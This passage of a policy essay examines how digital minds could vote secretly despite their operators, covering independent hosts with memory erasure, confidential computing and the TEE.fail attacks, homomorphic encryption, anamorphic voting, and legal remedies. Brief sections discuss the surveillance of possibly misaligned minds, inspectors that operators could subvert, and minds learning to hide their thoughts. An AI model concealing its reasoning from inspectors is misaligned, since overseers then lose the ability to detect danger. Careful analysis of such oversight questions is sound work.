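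A vote buyer could give a mind a secret formula that turns the kiosk's first printed code into a choice of envelope. The buyer could then tell a real credential from a fake one. A real credential would always fit the formula, but a fake would fit only by chance, because the voter has to pick the envelope for a fake before the kiosk prints anything. Restoring the mind's saved state and destroying the credential prevents this, because the mind brings nothing back from the booth.

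### What erasing the memory protects

If the host restores exactly the state it received, the operator gets back a mind it has already seen. However well the operator can read memories, it will find nothing about the vote, and neither will the company's next owner. A digital mind built always to tell the truth could honestly say that it did not know how it had voted. Human voters lack this protection because they remember how they voted.

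Cryptographers have proposed something similar for people. *An Incoercible E-Voting Scheme Based on Revised Simplified Verifiable Re-encryption Mix-nets* (2015) relies on an "erasable-state voting booth", which stops voters from memorising everything they exchange with the election authorities. This is meant to prevent even the voters from linking their identities to their recorded votes. But a person leaving the booth would still remember which candidate she chose.

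Erasure would have to be compulsory, because if minds could choose to keep the memory, operators could order them to keep it. Forster gave the same reason for compulsory secrecy in 1872.

If a mind's memory of voting is erased, it cannot check later that officials counted its vote correctly. It would have to do its checking on the host, for example by encrypting a practice ballot and opening it to see whether the software had recorded the right choice. The mind also loses whatever it worked out while deliberating, so it starts every election with opinions its operator already knows. The host could store the mind that voted and wake it for the next election, but after several elections the stored mind might disagree with the one that had been at work.

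The operator should keep its own copy of the mind paused in the meantime. If that copy kept working, there would be two minds with separate experiences, and erasing one would be harder to describe as forgetting. Bradley and Saad regard Emma's copies as distinct persons, and on that view the host would be killing a voter after every election.

### Where the procedure leaks

The operator controls the mind until the transfer, so it can alter the mind's values beforehand or send a loyal mind in place of a dissenting one. The fingerprint would reveal neither, because it shows only that the mind that returns is the one that left. The authority could compare the arriving mind with a state saved months earlier, but a mind the operator had not tampered with would also have changed in that time.

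The operator can also keep the saved state and run test copies from it, which would still work well on minds with firm opinions.

An operator might build a false booth by running a copy of the mind in an imitation of the independent host and watching it vote. As with Emma's staged tests, even a slight suspicion that the booth is false could be enough to make a mind obey. The mind could test the booth by choosing a fresh random number and asking the host to sign it with the election authority's private key, which a false booth could not do. A copy that failed to get the signature would know that its operator was watching and could vote as the operator wished, so the operator would learn little about the real vote. This defence fails if the operator can edit the copy to accept a false signature.

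The operator may refuse the transfer, and only a legal duty could prevent that. It might refuse for an honest reason, because the mind could be the company's most valuable asset and the host could steal it. Bostrom and Shulman also consider how such a theft affects the mind, writing that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

Whoever runs the independent host briefly has every power the operator had, and could read the vote, change the mind or secretly keep a copy. A mind might also obey the operator if it had even a slight fear that the host would report its vote.

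Bostrom and Shulman suggest that parties who distrust each other could come to trust the same software if the code were published, or if the less expert party designed the system and the more expert party inspected it, which would make it harder to hide a function. An election authority could likewise design the host's software and let AI companies examine it. The companies would still need evidence that the host was running the software they had examined.

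### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to provide that evidence and to hide data from the people who run a machine. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts this area's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report of the software loaded at launch, which someone elsewhere can check before trusting the machine. On Nvidia's chips, the protection covers a model's weights (its learned parameters), activations, prompts and output.

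The designers did not intend this protection to stop someone who tampers with the hardware, so a digital mind that votes on its operator's own machine cannot count on the operator seeing only encrypted data. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, customers need not trust a cloud company to manage the machine's software, but must trust it not to attack the running hardware physically. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says the designers gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for very low computing overhead.

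Researchers have since shown how little such an attack costs. The Hacker News (2025) reported the disclosure of an attack called TEE.fail in October 2025, weeks after two others. In a summary of the work, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that they needed physical access to a machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Their main findings were:

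- They extracted secret attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and had trusted status.
- With those keys they could forge attestations, so a machine with no protection could pass as a protected one.
- They passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads without any protection, by using an attestation from a different computer.
- They also extracted signing keys from inside a protected area on AMD's newest server processors.

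Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in its current processors with a software update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise says that defending against TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both 2025 attacks, requires changes to the hardware.

A digital mind needs protection from its operator, who would usually have physical access to the hardware. A forged attestation could leave the mind worse off than no protection at all, like a human voter who trusts a ballot that isn't secret.

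Until new hardware arrives, *TEE Anchor* recommends checking which organisation manages a machine. For digital minds, this would again require an independent host, because the authority would have to confirm that someone other than the operator held the machine. Confidential computing could still stop hackers and most of the host's own staff from reading minds, and attestations would give companies some assurance about the software if they trusted whoever had physical access.

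### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption protects data without relying on secure hardware. A client encrypts data and sends it to a server, which computes on it without decrypting it and returns an encrypted answer that only the client can read. The method is very slow because the server has to approximate most operations other than addition and multiplication with long chains of those two, and must periodically refresh the encrypted data so that the computation can continue.

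Speeds are improving quickly. *Cerium* (2025) reported that no earlier work had run Llama 3 8B, a small language model with about 8 billion parameters, under this encryption from start to finish. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, processed a 128-token input in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

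You and colleagues do not give a time for the same model without encryption, but a rough estimate of the slowdown is possible. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it needs at least 5 milliseconds or so to read them all once. The encrypted run took about 20,000 times as long. An ordinary run would take somewhat longer than this minimum, so the real slowdown may be nearer 10,000 times.

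Those times cover reading an input. A mind that reasons in words would also have to produce them, and *Cachemir* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B takes 1.61 minutes to generate each token under encryption. At that rate, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 27 hours. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token, depending on the model and the length of the text.

Nobody knows whether a whole mind would slow down by the same factor. If it did, an hour's thought would take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. Encryption might still be practical for a very fast mind. A mind that normally ran at 1,000 times human speed would need 3.6 seconds to think what a person thinks in an hour. Under encryption it would need about 10 hours, which would fit within an ordinary voting period.

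Memory could be a bigger obstacle. *Rosemary* (2026) reports that homomorphic encryption multiplies memory use by 1,000 to 100,000, and that Llama 3 8B can require about 112 terabytes, 7,000 times the size of its parameters. At the same ratio, a mind a hundred times larger would need 11,200 terabytes. But the requirement depends heavily on the design. Fan and colleagues used only 58.9 gibibytes of memory on the chip itself.

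Speed and memory aside, existing systems still leave much of a mind exposed to its operator. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server cannot read the prompt or the activations, but it holds the model's weights unencrypted. The operator would not know what a mind was reading or thinking, but could still run test copies on guesses about what it had read. Encrypting the weights too would help only if the operator had not kept an unencrypted copy. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol, but an operator could stop the computation at any time.

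Someone outside the operator's hardware also has to hold the decryption key, and whoever has it could read the entire mind. An election authority could divide the key among several organisations, as many voting systems do with the key that opens the ballots. Another method, secure multi-party computation, divides the data itself among several computers so that none of them sees all of it. Fan and colleagues point out that this requires the parties to exchange large amounts of data and often depends on them not colluding.

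Homomorphic encryption would protect a mind well against repeated rollback. An operator could still restore the encrypted mind and make it decide again, but could not see any of the decisions and so would not know which one to keep.

### If the election officials are dishonest

A mind that is safe from its operator may still face dishonest officials, particularly if the government is the operator. If all the authorities that share the decryption key collude, they can read every ballot. According to Keeler and Smyth, only decentralised systems are known to keep votes secret when officials break the counting rules, and these are unsuitable for large elections.

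*Anamorphic Voting*, by Giustolisi, Rakeei and Lenzini, proposes a way for voters to express dissent even under a regime that holds every election key and controls every channel of communication. The voter casts the ballot the regime demands, but hides her true choice in the random numbers used to encrypt that ballot. Only an outside auditor can recover her choice.

One version works in systems that allow re-voting. These systems use ElGamal encryption, which turns a vote m into the pair (g^r, m × P^r). Here g is a public number, P is the election's public key and r is a random number that the voter's device picks. The auditor has a private key d and publishes D = g^d. The voter casts two ballots, choosing r₁ at random for the first and calculating r₂ for the second:

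r₂ = H(D^r₁ × g^s)

The number s stands for her true choice, and H is a hash function, which turns its input into a number that looks random. The auditor raises g^r₁ from the first ballot to the power d, which gives D^r₁. It then tries each candidate's number as s until the resulting g^r₂ matches the first part of the second ballot. The regime does not know d, so it sees two ordinary ballots for its own candidate.

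Giustolisi and colleagues show that versions of this method work with Estonia's internet voting system and three others. But the hidden choice never enters the official count, so even if enough people used the method for the auditor to show that many votes for the regime were insincere, the regime would still win. The paper leaves a formal definition and proofs for future work. The method could also harm voters, since a coercer could take the auditor's place and use the hidden message as a receipt.

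Anamorphic voting requires a device that lets the voter choose the random numbers. Giustolisi and colleagues note that the app Estonians use to sign their ballots might not allow this, so a voter could need a modified version. A digital mind would normally vote on its operator's hardware. If the operator supplied the random numbers, the mind could not hide a message, and if the operator could read the mind, it would see the mind's true choice anyway. Anamorphic voting would therefore help a digital mind only if something else already hid its thoughts from the operator.

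### Which threats each method answers

| Threat | Independent host with erasure | Confidential computing on the operator's machine | Homomorphic encryption | Anamorphic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reads the vote or the thinking behind it | Prevents it if the host is honest | Fails if the operator attacks the hardware | Prevents it if the key holders are honest | No help |
| Operator runs test copies | Makes them less accurate | Helps only if the operator has no unencrypted copy | Helps only if the operator has no unencrypted copy | No help |
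| Operator restores the mind until it votes the "right" way | Prevents it during the visit | Fails if the operator attacks the hardware | Hides which attempt succeeded | No help |
| Operator refuses to let the mind vote | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Officials open individual ballots | No help | No help | No help | Tells an auditor the true choice |
| Creator sets the mind's values beforehand | No help, unless deliberation changes them | No help | No help | No help |

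If a data-centre company creates minds that oppose hardware taxes, they would still vote against those taxes after moving to an honest host or having their thoughts encrypted. Time on the host might persuade some of them to change their position, but erasing their memories of it would then restore the opinions the company gave them. Encryption could also help the company by preventing inspectors from looking for a planted loyalty. An election authority would have to examine a mind and its training records before encryption began.

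## Which legal duties could protect voters from their operators?

An independent host can protect a digital mind only if the mind's operator lets it go there, and an unwilling operator would allow that only if the law required it. No electoral law sets out operators' duties to digital voters. American law does deal with human voters whose employer is nearby when they vote, but applying it to operators is an inference.

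### Employers in the polling booth

Some people cannot mark a ballot without help, and whoever helps them will usually see how they vote. Section 208 of the US Voting Rights Act, which Congress added in 1982, lets voters choose their helper if they need one because of blindness, disability or an inability to read or write. They may choose anyone except their employer, the employer's agent, or an officer or agent of their union (U.S. Code, *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, copy dated April 2026).

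Section 208 bars a voter's employer from helping them vote, even if the employer has done nothing wrong. The voter doesn't have to prove a threat, and a poll worker only has to find out who the helper is. Other helpers make promises, which are harder to check than their identity. The City of Norfolk's *Assistance in Voting* requires the helper to agree to mark the ballot as the voter instructs, and not to try to influence the voter or reveal the vote.

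An operator has more power over a voter than any helper does, because its hardware carries out every step of the mind's thinking. By the reasoning of Section 208, the law should bar an operator from running its minds while they vote, even without evidence of abuse. The law would have to name operators, because a company that owns a mind may not legally be its employer, and Section 208 doesn't exclude landlords or creditors, who can have as much power over a voter as an employer does.

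A second rule concerns company elections. Many American workers hold shares in their own employer through a pension plan, and the shares carry votes. Managers may care a great deal about those votes if, for instance, an outsider is trying to take over the company. Under a 1974 law known as ERISA, the people who run a pension plan, called fiduciaries, can escape liability for losses that result from members' own investment choices. The Code of Federal Regulations' *ERISA section 404(c) plans* (2012) lists extra conditions for plans that offer the employer's shares, including these:

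- Members receive the same information as other shareholders and decide how to vote their own shares.
- The plan has procedures to keep their votes confidential, except where other laws require disclosure.
- A named fiduciary checks that the procedures are good enough and that the plan follows them.
- An independent fiduciary, with no ties to the plan's sponsor, steps in where the employer might exert undue influence.

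Fidelity's *Compliance with ERISA Section 404(c)* gives a tender offer, in which a bidder offers to buy shareholders' shares, as an example of when a plan needs the independent fiduciary. Plans have to meet these conditions only to get protection from liability, so the conditions don't bind every pension plan. The section was still in force in August 2026, according to the contents list in eCFR's *Rules and Regulations for Fiduciary Responsibility*.

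Under the same regulation, a member's choice is not independent if the fiduciary or sponsor exerted improper influence, if a fiduciary concealed important non-public facts about the investment, or if a fiduciary accepted instructions from someone it knew to be legally incompetent. An operator that hid news from a mind before an election would be doing something close to the second. None of these conditions clearly covers a member whose employer had designed his preferences.

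The state could offer operators a similar bargain. If an operator sent its minds to an independent host to vote and accepted an outside monitor, courts would presume that its later decisions about those minds had nothing to do with politics. An operator that refused and then deleted a dissenter would have to prove that it had an innocent reason. This would help because the hardest part of most reprisal cases is proving the motive for something that operators also do for ordinary commercial reasons.

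### Laws on brain data

Legislators have begun to restrict the reading of human brains. By August 2026, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont had given brain data some protection, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026). Employers mostly use brain-reading technology to detect tiredness or loss of focus, for example through headbands worn by truck drivers and miners. Critics fear that managers will one day use it to gain an advantage in pay negotiations or to stop workers from unionizing.

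California has gone furthest in restricting employers. On 30 September 2026 its governor signed AB 1883, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or collect their neural data, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). Employers may still use such tools to ensure safety. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation.

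These laws would do little for a digital mind, even if a court counted it as a person:

- AB 1883 defines neural data as information from measuring an employee's central or peripheral nervous system. An AI system has no such thing, although a lawyer might argue that an emulated brain does.
- Colorado protects biological data, including neural data, if someone uses it or intends to use it for identification, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. An operator already knows which mind it is running and wants to learn its opinions.
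- Vermont's new privacy law, also due to take effect in January 2027, counts inferences and predictions about a person as personal data. But the National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026) reports that it doesn't apply to people acting as employees. The same is true of the new laws in Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma.

Vermont's law therefore covers predictions but not employees. California's covers employees, but its definition of neural data excludes anything an employer infers from other sources, such as a worker's messages. A law for digital minds would work better if it protected information such as political opinions and voting intentions however the operator obtained it, whether by direct reading, prediction or running test copies.

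The U.S. Code already protects that kind of information in one narrow setting. In certain federal surveys of voter registration and turnout, nobody may force respondents to reveal how they voted or why, and interviewers must tell them that they can refuse.

A penalty the size of California's would not deter an operator that wanted to control an election. Suppose an operator unlawfully read 100,000 minds, each reading counted as one violation, and investigators could prove 100 of those readings. The operator would pay at most $50,000, or 50 cents for each mind it read.

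### Catching an operator that reads its minds

An operator could read a digital mind without changing it, so neither the mind nor an inspector who examined it later could tell. The evidence would be in the operator's logs, in what its staff knew and in how it treated dissenters afterwards. A law could reward employees who reported breaches, but if the operator automated the reading, few employees might know about it.

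An election authority could also use decoys, placing minds with known political opinions on the operator's hardware and comparing what happened to supporters and opponents. If the operator deleted half of the opponents and a fifth of the supporters, about 20 decoys of each kind would make the difference twice its standard error. Decoys would miss much smaller differences, which can still frighten a mind with much to lose. Decoys would also be minds, so the authority would be deliberately putting them in danger and would at least have to keep backups of them.

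Hidden test copies and rollbacks use computing power, which a regulator could measure. The table compares some hidden runs with the normal daily computing of an operator that runs 1,000 minds all day. Time is measured as the minds experience it.

| Hidden run | Share of a normal day's computing |
|---|---|
| One test copy of each mind, run for a minute | 0.07% |
| One test copy of each mind, run for an hour | 4% |
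| 20 tries with each mind, each lasting a day | 2,000% |

A meter would probably reveal mass rollback, unless the operator spread it over months or used machines the regulator didn't know about. It would miss a one-minute test of every mind, because the extra computation would be lost in normal daily variation. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. That would make hidden machines harder to use, but it would also give the government a way to spy on every digital voter.

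### A freeze on deletion and rollback

A rule that doesn't depend on motive is easier to enforce. The law could forbid operators from deleting, restoring or pausing any registered voter between the close of registration and the end of the count. The authority would keep a list of voters and check that each one arrived at the independent host. If a mind was missing, the operator would have broken the law, whether it acted for political or commercial reasons.

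A roll call would not reveal that an operator had restored a mind to an earlier version, because the restored mind would still be present. The authority could require operators to submit fingerprints of each mind's state every hour, which would stop them from secretly restoring last week's version. However, an operator could run many versions of the mind at once and submit fingerprints only from the one it preferred. Moving the mind to the independent host as soon as the freeze began would prevent this, but the operator would lose the mind's work for the whole period.

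Even without that, a freeze would burden companies. A company that normally replaced 200 of its 1,000 minds each month would have to postpone the replacements or find room for both the old minds and the new ones. The freeze would also need an exception for emergencies, such as a mind attacking a hospital's computers shortly before an election. The exception could allow the operator to pause the mind but not delete it, and require the operator to deposit the saved state with the authority. Bostrom and Shulman make a related suggestion that developers preserve the states of early AI systems, so that they could take urgent safety measures now and compensate the systems later.

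The freeze would stop an operator from removing its opponents just before they voted, but it would only postpone reprisals. An operator that had learned how a mind voted could delete it once the freeze ended, unless the mind could move elsewhere first.

### The right to leave

A right to move to another host reduces what a mind can lose. In the obedience model, the mind threatened with deletion obeyed once the monitoring gap exceeded 0.00001. Suppose it can always leave before the operator acts, and would lose work and friendships worth 5,000 by leaving. With c still at 10, it would obey only once the gap exceeded 10 divided by 5,000, or 0.002, so the operator would need a gap 200 times as large to control its vote.

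The mind also needs a way to ask to leave without its operator knowing. The independent host could privately ask every mind that comes to vote whether it wants to leave, and not return those that do. To block such a request, an operator would probably have to keep the mind from the host, which the roll call would reveal.

A company that has spent a fortune training a mind could reasonably object if a rival persuaded the mind to leave and take the company's technology with it. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law might have to restrict AI systems from selling the valuable intellectual property they embody, since otherwise few companies would invest in making them. As a compromise, the law could let the mind live and work elsewhere but forbid its new host to copy it or study its design.

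Some minds could not afford to use the right. Shulman and Bostrom point out that companies could keep making digital minds until wages only just cover the cost of running them. A mind with no savings could not then rent its own hardware, just as a Chilean estate worker could not afford to buy a farm. The state could run a public host for such minds, but a creator might then produce a million voters and leave taxpayers to pay for them.

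An operator that keeps a saved state of a mind after it leaves could also restart that state in the conditions the mind wanted to escape. A stronger right would let a mind leave certain conditions permanently, and would forbid anyone to reload a copy that had objected to being reloaded. An operator could get around that ban by loading a copy saved before the mind first objected, so the ban would have to cover every earlier state of a mind that had left.

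Breaches of this ban would be hard to detect, since the copy might work on a private machine for years. The copy could not give the operator an extra vote, because the authority's list would show that the registered voter had moved. But the operator could still threaten to mistreat the copy, and a voter that cared about its copies might obey even after escaping.

### Inspecting a mind without exposing its vote

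To find out whether a creator has planted a loyalty in a mind, somebody has to examine the mind or the way it was made. If the data-centre company has made minds that oppose hardware taxes, an inspector who discovers this in a particular mind also learns how it will vote on those taxes. Better inspections therefore reveal more about how minds will vote. The federal survey rule protects a person's reasons for voting as well as the vote, and an inspector looking for planted loyalties would want to see those reasons.

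Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would report only crimes and then forget what it saw. Such an inspector might reduce the conflict, and its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. They propose it for private hardware in general, so applying it to elections is this report's inference.

The inspector's report could expose a vote even if it contained only a yes or a no. If the inspector told the authority that the company had planted opposition to hardware taxes in a named mind, anyone who read the report would know how that mind would probably vote. The inspector could instead report that the company had planted loyalties somewhere among its 500 minds, without naming any of them. A court could then fine the company, but it couldn't exclude the affected minds or help them. The inspector would also have to refuse to report on very small groups,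 because an operator could otherwise submit its minds one at a time and get a report on each.

The definition of the crime matters just as much. A government could tell the inspector to report "dangerous extremism" and define this to include support for the opposition. It would then receive a list of dissenters even if the inspector followed its instructions and forgot everything else. An offence of planting a loyalty should therefore depend on what the creator did, never just on what the mind believes.

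Forgetting also makes the inspector worse at its job. Some offences, such as deleting dissenters at a slightly higher rate, are visible only across many minds. An inspector that forgot each mind before examining the next would miss them unless it kept a running total until it had seen the whole fleet. Appeals would be harder still, because the inspector could not explain its finding if the company denied the charge, and the company might alter the minds before a second inspector arrived. The authority could seal a copy of each mind as evidence, but that copy would contain the political opinions the inspector was supposed to forget.

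The most serious weakness is that the inspector is itself a digital mind. If it runs on the operator's hardware, the operator has the same power over it as over a voter. The operator could save the inspector's state just before its memories were erased, then read the opinions of every mind on the premises. Publishing the source code does not prevent this, because the operator still controls the machine the code runs on. The inspection would have to take place on independent hardware and be done by someone whom neither the operator nor the voters had reason to fear.

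An authority could avoid some of the problems with inspecting digital minds by inspecting their creators instead. A company's training records, instructions to engineers and rejected designs might show, for example, that it had kept only the minds that opposed a particular tax. Creators could falsify or destroy such records, but the law could require them to deposit copies throughout training, before anyone knew which records would matter.

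The authority could also examine each mind once, when its creator finishes it, and then leave its thoughts private. A mind's vote would then be secret only if its opinions later changed, because the inspection would have revealed its original ones. The inspection would also miss anything the operator did to the mind afterwards.

### The safety case for keeping minds open

There is a strong argument against giving digital minds much mental privacy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, may be very dangerous until society has ways to police them, and may need close surveillance in the meantime. They add that a sufficiently capable AI might create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them, so protective rules might have to cover even private thinking. On this view, keeping a digital mind's vote secret does not justify the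 risk of making that mind impossible to inspect.

One reply is that someone must inspect digital minds for safety, but it need not be the operator. A safety inspector could search a mind for plans to cause harm and be forbidden to report its political opinions. The inspector would tell the operator only which minds it must stop. This is less convincing where the operator is the only organisation that understands the mind well enough to inspect it, as may be true of the newest systems.

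Operators could also easily abuse the safety argument. An operator might think a mind has the wrong goals because it intends to vote for stricter regulation of the operator. California's exemption for tools that ensure safety may be sensible for truck drivers, but an operator could use the same wording to justify reading every mind it ran. Surveillance might make minds less safe, if those that feared reprisals for their politics learned to hide their thoughts and used the same skill to hide worse things.

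As long as nobody can reliably tell dangerous minds from safe ones, the case for inspecting them seems stronger than the case against. That case supports letting an independent inspector check for danger, but it gives operators no reason to record their minds' political opinions or to read those minds more closely as an election approaches.

### Who may create voters?

None of these duties would stop the data-centre company from filling the electoral roll with minds that sincerely agree with it. That leaves the two remedies Bostrom and Shulman name: changing the "one person, one vote" rule or regulating who may create such minds.

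Shulman and Bostrom consider what people would do if humans could copy themselves. They expect that constitutions would change to stop the side that could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning. One possible change they mention is requiring people to share their voting power with their copies. If a woman made 999 copies of herself, she and the copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. Together they would still have one vote, so she would gain no voting power by copying herself.

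The rule is harsh on copies that grow apart. After twenty years, one of the thousand might have a different job, friends and politics, and still have a thousandth of a vote. The law could let each copy's share grow with age, but it would have to measure age in calendar years, because a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through eighteen years in less than a week.

An operator could also abuse a rule that makes copies share one vote. Suppose it makes 99 copies of a mind that opposes it, without that mind's permission, and alters the copies to support the operator. The original would then have a hundredth of a vote, and the operator's supporters would have the rest. The rule should therefore apply only when a voter has freely chosen to copy itself. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass-replication might face limits on their political power, which would also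 prevent this abuse.

Such limits are hard to reconcile with Bostrom and Shulman's own principle that two beings that differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. They answer that equal status does not always require equal treatment, and that removing the incentive to mass-produce voters could justify the difference. This gives society a reason to impose the limit but does little for the copy, which loses political power because of someone else's crime.

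If minds shared their creator's vote, those created by a company would get nothing, because a company has no vote. The law could instead give all of a company's minds a single vote between them, but the company might then set up a thousand subsidiaries and have each create one mind.

English landowners once did much the same with land. To vote in a county election, a man needed a freehold worth at least forty shillings a year, so a landowner could create voters by dividing an estate into small holdings, transferring them to dependants before an election and taking them back afterwards. In 1696, Parliament made transfers void if their purpose was to multiply votes. An Act of 1711 treated a transfer as final even if the recipient had agreed to give the land back, so the landowner risked losing it.

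The first approach would work badly for digital minds. A court would have to determine why a company had created a mind, and cancelling the mind's vote would punish the voter. The second approach is more promising. If a creator registers a mind as an independent voter, the law could hold the creator to that claim by forbidding it to delete the mind, restore it to an earlier state or prevent it from leaving. Companies would then have to give up control over every voter they registered. However, a tenant who kept the land could vote as he liked because the landowner had not designed his opinions, whereas a mind designed to oppose a tax would go on opposing it after its release.

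Even so, the law could make creating voters slow and expensive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that if people could have a baby every few minutes, parents might have to post a bond to cover their children's needs or obtain a permit under a quota. With an arbitrary bond of $5,000 per mind, creating 100,000 voters would require $500 million up front. If new minds had to wait several calendar years before voting, their creators would have to guess far in advance which issues would matter. Both rules would favour rich creators with long-term interests, such as the data-centre company, which could be confident that it would still dislike hardware taxes in ten years.

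Another option is to give less weight to voters who resemble one another, so that a thousand near-identical minds would count for little more than one. A creator could evade this by varying traits unrelated to politics, such as each mind's favourite colour. Officials could detect that only by comparing the minds' political opinions directly, which would end the secret ballot for every voter they compared.

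A quota is harder to evade, but somebody has to decide who receives the permits, and a government could favour creators who supported it. Bostrom and Shulman say that people should prefer to create minds whose preferences, taken together, don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. That may help keep the peace, but using it as a test for new voters would let the present majority choose the opinions of the next electorate. A lottery for permits would avoid this, provided that winners couldn't sell them.

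## Should minds that cannot vote independently be excluded, or vote openly?

Limits on creating voters don't help minds that already exist. Suppose an election is a month away and an operator won't let its minds move to an independent host. A legislature could leave those minds off the electoral roll, or it could publish their votes so that the operator is no longer the only one who sees them. Long before computers existed, people argued for both policies for servants, tenants and labourers.

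### The argument for exclusion

In October 1647, officers and soldiers of the army that had defeated Charles I met at Putney, near London, to debate who should elect Parliament. Colonel Thomas Rainborough argued that even the poorest man in England owed no obedience to a government he had no voice in choosing. Maximilian Petty, a civilian who also wanted a much wider franchise, wanted to exclude servants, apprentices and people who lived on alms, because they "depend upon the will of other men" and would be afraid to displease them. He also thought their masters already represented them.

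More than a century later, Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, defended the property qualification for voters on similar grounds. It excluded people "esteemed to have no will of their own", who would be tempted to vote under someone else's influence. He argued that this would give a rich or artful man a larger share in the election than was compatible with general liberty. For example, a landlord with 100 obedient tenants effectively casts 101 votes. Excluding the tenants leaves him with one, like any other independent voter.

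Immanuel Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), divided citizens into active ones, who could vote, and passive ones, who could not. Passive citizens included apprentices, domestic servants, all women, and in general anyone who relied on another person for food and protection. Kant did not count people in the service of the state as dependent in this sense. He insisted that passive citizens were still free and equal as human beings, and that the law must let anyone work their way up to active status.

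A digital mind that needs its operator's hardware to think would be a passive citizen by Kant's standard, unless the operator was the state. But a government that runs digital voters has at least as much reason to control them as a company does, so Kant's exception would give the vote to the minds most dangerous to everyone else. His requirement that people be able to leave the passive class is more useful. The law could meet it only by giving digital minds a way to become independent without their operators' permission.

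All three arguments relied on rough signs of dependence, such as wages, alms or a lack of property. These were poor evidence of how anyone would vote. The men who sold their votes at Beverley in 1868 had all met the legal qualification.

### What the secret ballot changed

Blackstone conceded that if every man were likely to vote freely, then every man, however poor, should have a vote, because members of Parliament had power over his property, liberty and life. A secret ballot makes a dependent man more likely to vote freely, so by Blackstone's own reasoning it removes much of the case for excluding him.

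Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872 and extended the vote to most male householders in the counties in 1884. The 1884 Act included men whose house came with their job, as long as their employer did not live there too. By then Parliament was willing to give the vote to a labourer whose employer could evict him, but it still wanted the two to live apart.

The law could also keep the patron away from the voter instead of excluding the voter. Blackstone writes that soldiers quartered in a town had to withdraw at least two miles before an election and stay away until the day after the poll. An excise officer who tried to persuade anyone how to vote forfeited £100 and could never hold office again. An independent host would protect a digital mind in roughly the way the two-mile rule protected townspeople.

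But if an operator can still read, test or restore its minds, Blackstone's condition is not met and his case for exclusion applies again. Suppose a million independent voters divide 510,000 to 490,000, and an operator controls the votes of another 50,000 minds. If it backs the smaller side, that side wins by 540,000 to 510,000. The operator has then decided the election, even though every ballot came from a registered voter.

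### What exclusion does to the excluded

Bradley and Saad count disenfranchisement among the wrongs that OpenMind does to Emma, the imaginary emulation. Laws and economic arrangements govern her life, and she can form a view of them about as well as an ordinary adult can, but she has no effective way to influence them. OpenMind doesn't even let her develop political opinions, because it wants a product that won't annoy any customers. Bradley and Saad argue that rational agents with capacities like hers have a significant interest in having a say.

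Giving Emma a ballot would not by itself right this wrong. If OpenMind chose her opinions and watched her vote, she would still have no effective say, and OpenMind would have an extra vote. Excluding her would prevent the extra vote but still leave her without a say. It would also penalise her for a power that only OpenMind holds.

Whether a being belongs to a democratic people is a separate question. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) examine two common answers in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone subject to the law. They conclude that neither principle settles the question without also specifying what kind of being it applies to.

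The loosest reading of the all-affected principle would already include existing AI systems, and viruses too, because anything that pursues goals has interests of a sort. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore suggest that the principle needs to specify which interests deserve political concern, perhaps those of sentient beings. The all-subjected principle has a similar difficulty. If legal personhood is enough, legislators can include anything by making it a legal person, as some legal systems have already done with rivers. A stricter version requires the ability to follow the law and to recognise its authority as legitimate. Recognising legitimacy takes moral reasoning, and Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg are unsure whether any future AI will be capable of it in the relevant sense.

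Emma could probably pass all these tests. She can suffer, follow rules, and make judgements about legitimate authority, as she did when she concluded that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems. Yet OpenMind controls her completely. A mind can therefore have a good claim to membership before it can vote independently, and that claim is a reason to make it independent.

Exclusion gives operators little reason to help with that. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 minds, of which 600 would vote against its candidate if they were free and 400 would vote for it:

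- If officials count the votes while the operator controls them, its candidate gains 1,000 votes.
- If the law excludes dependent minds, its candidate gains nothing.
- If the operator makes all 1,000 minds independent, its candidate loses by 200 votes among them.

Exclusion has the benefit of removing the reward for controlling votes. But the operator still does better by keeping the minds dependent than by freeing them all. It would do best by freeing only the 400 supporters, so the law can't let operators choose which minds become independent.

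A legislature also couldn't justify excluding these minds on the grounds that they don't want the vote, because their developers may have designed them not to want it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that developers have an incentive to train AI systems to prefer servitude.

### The risk of handing over power

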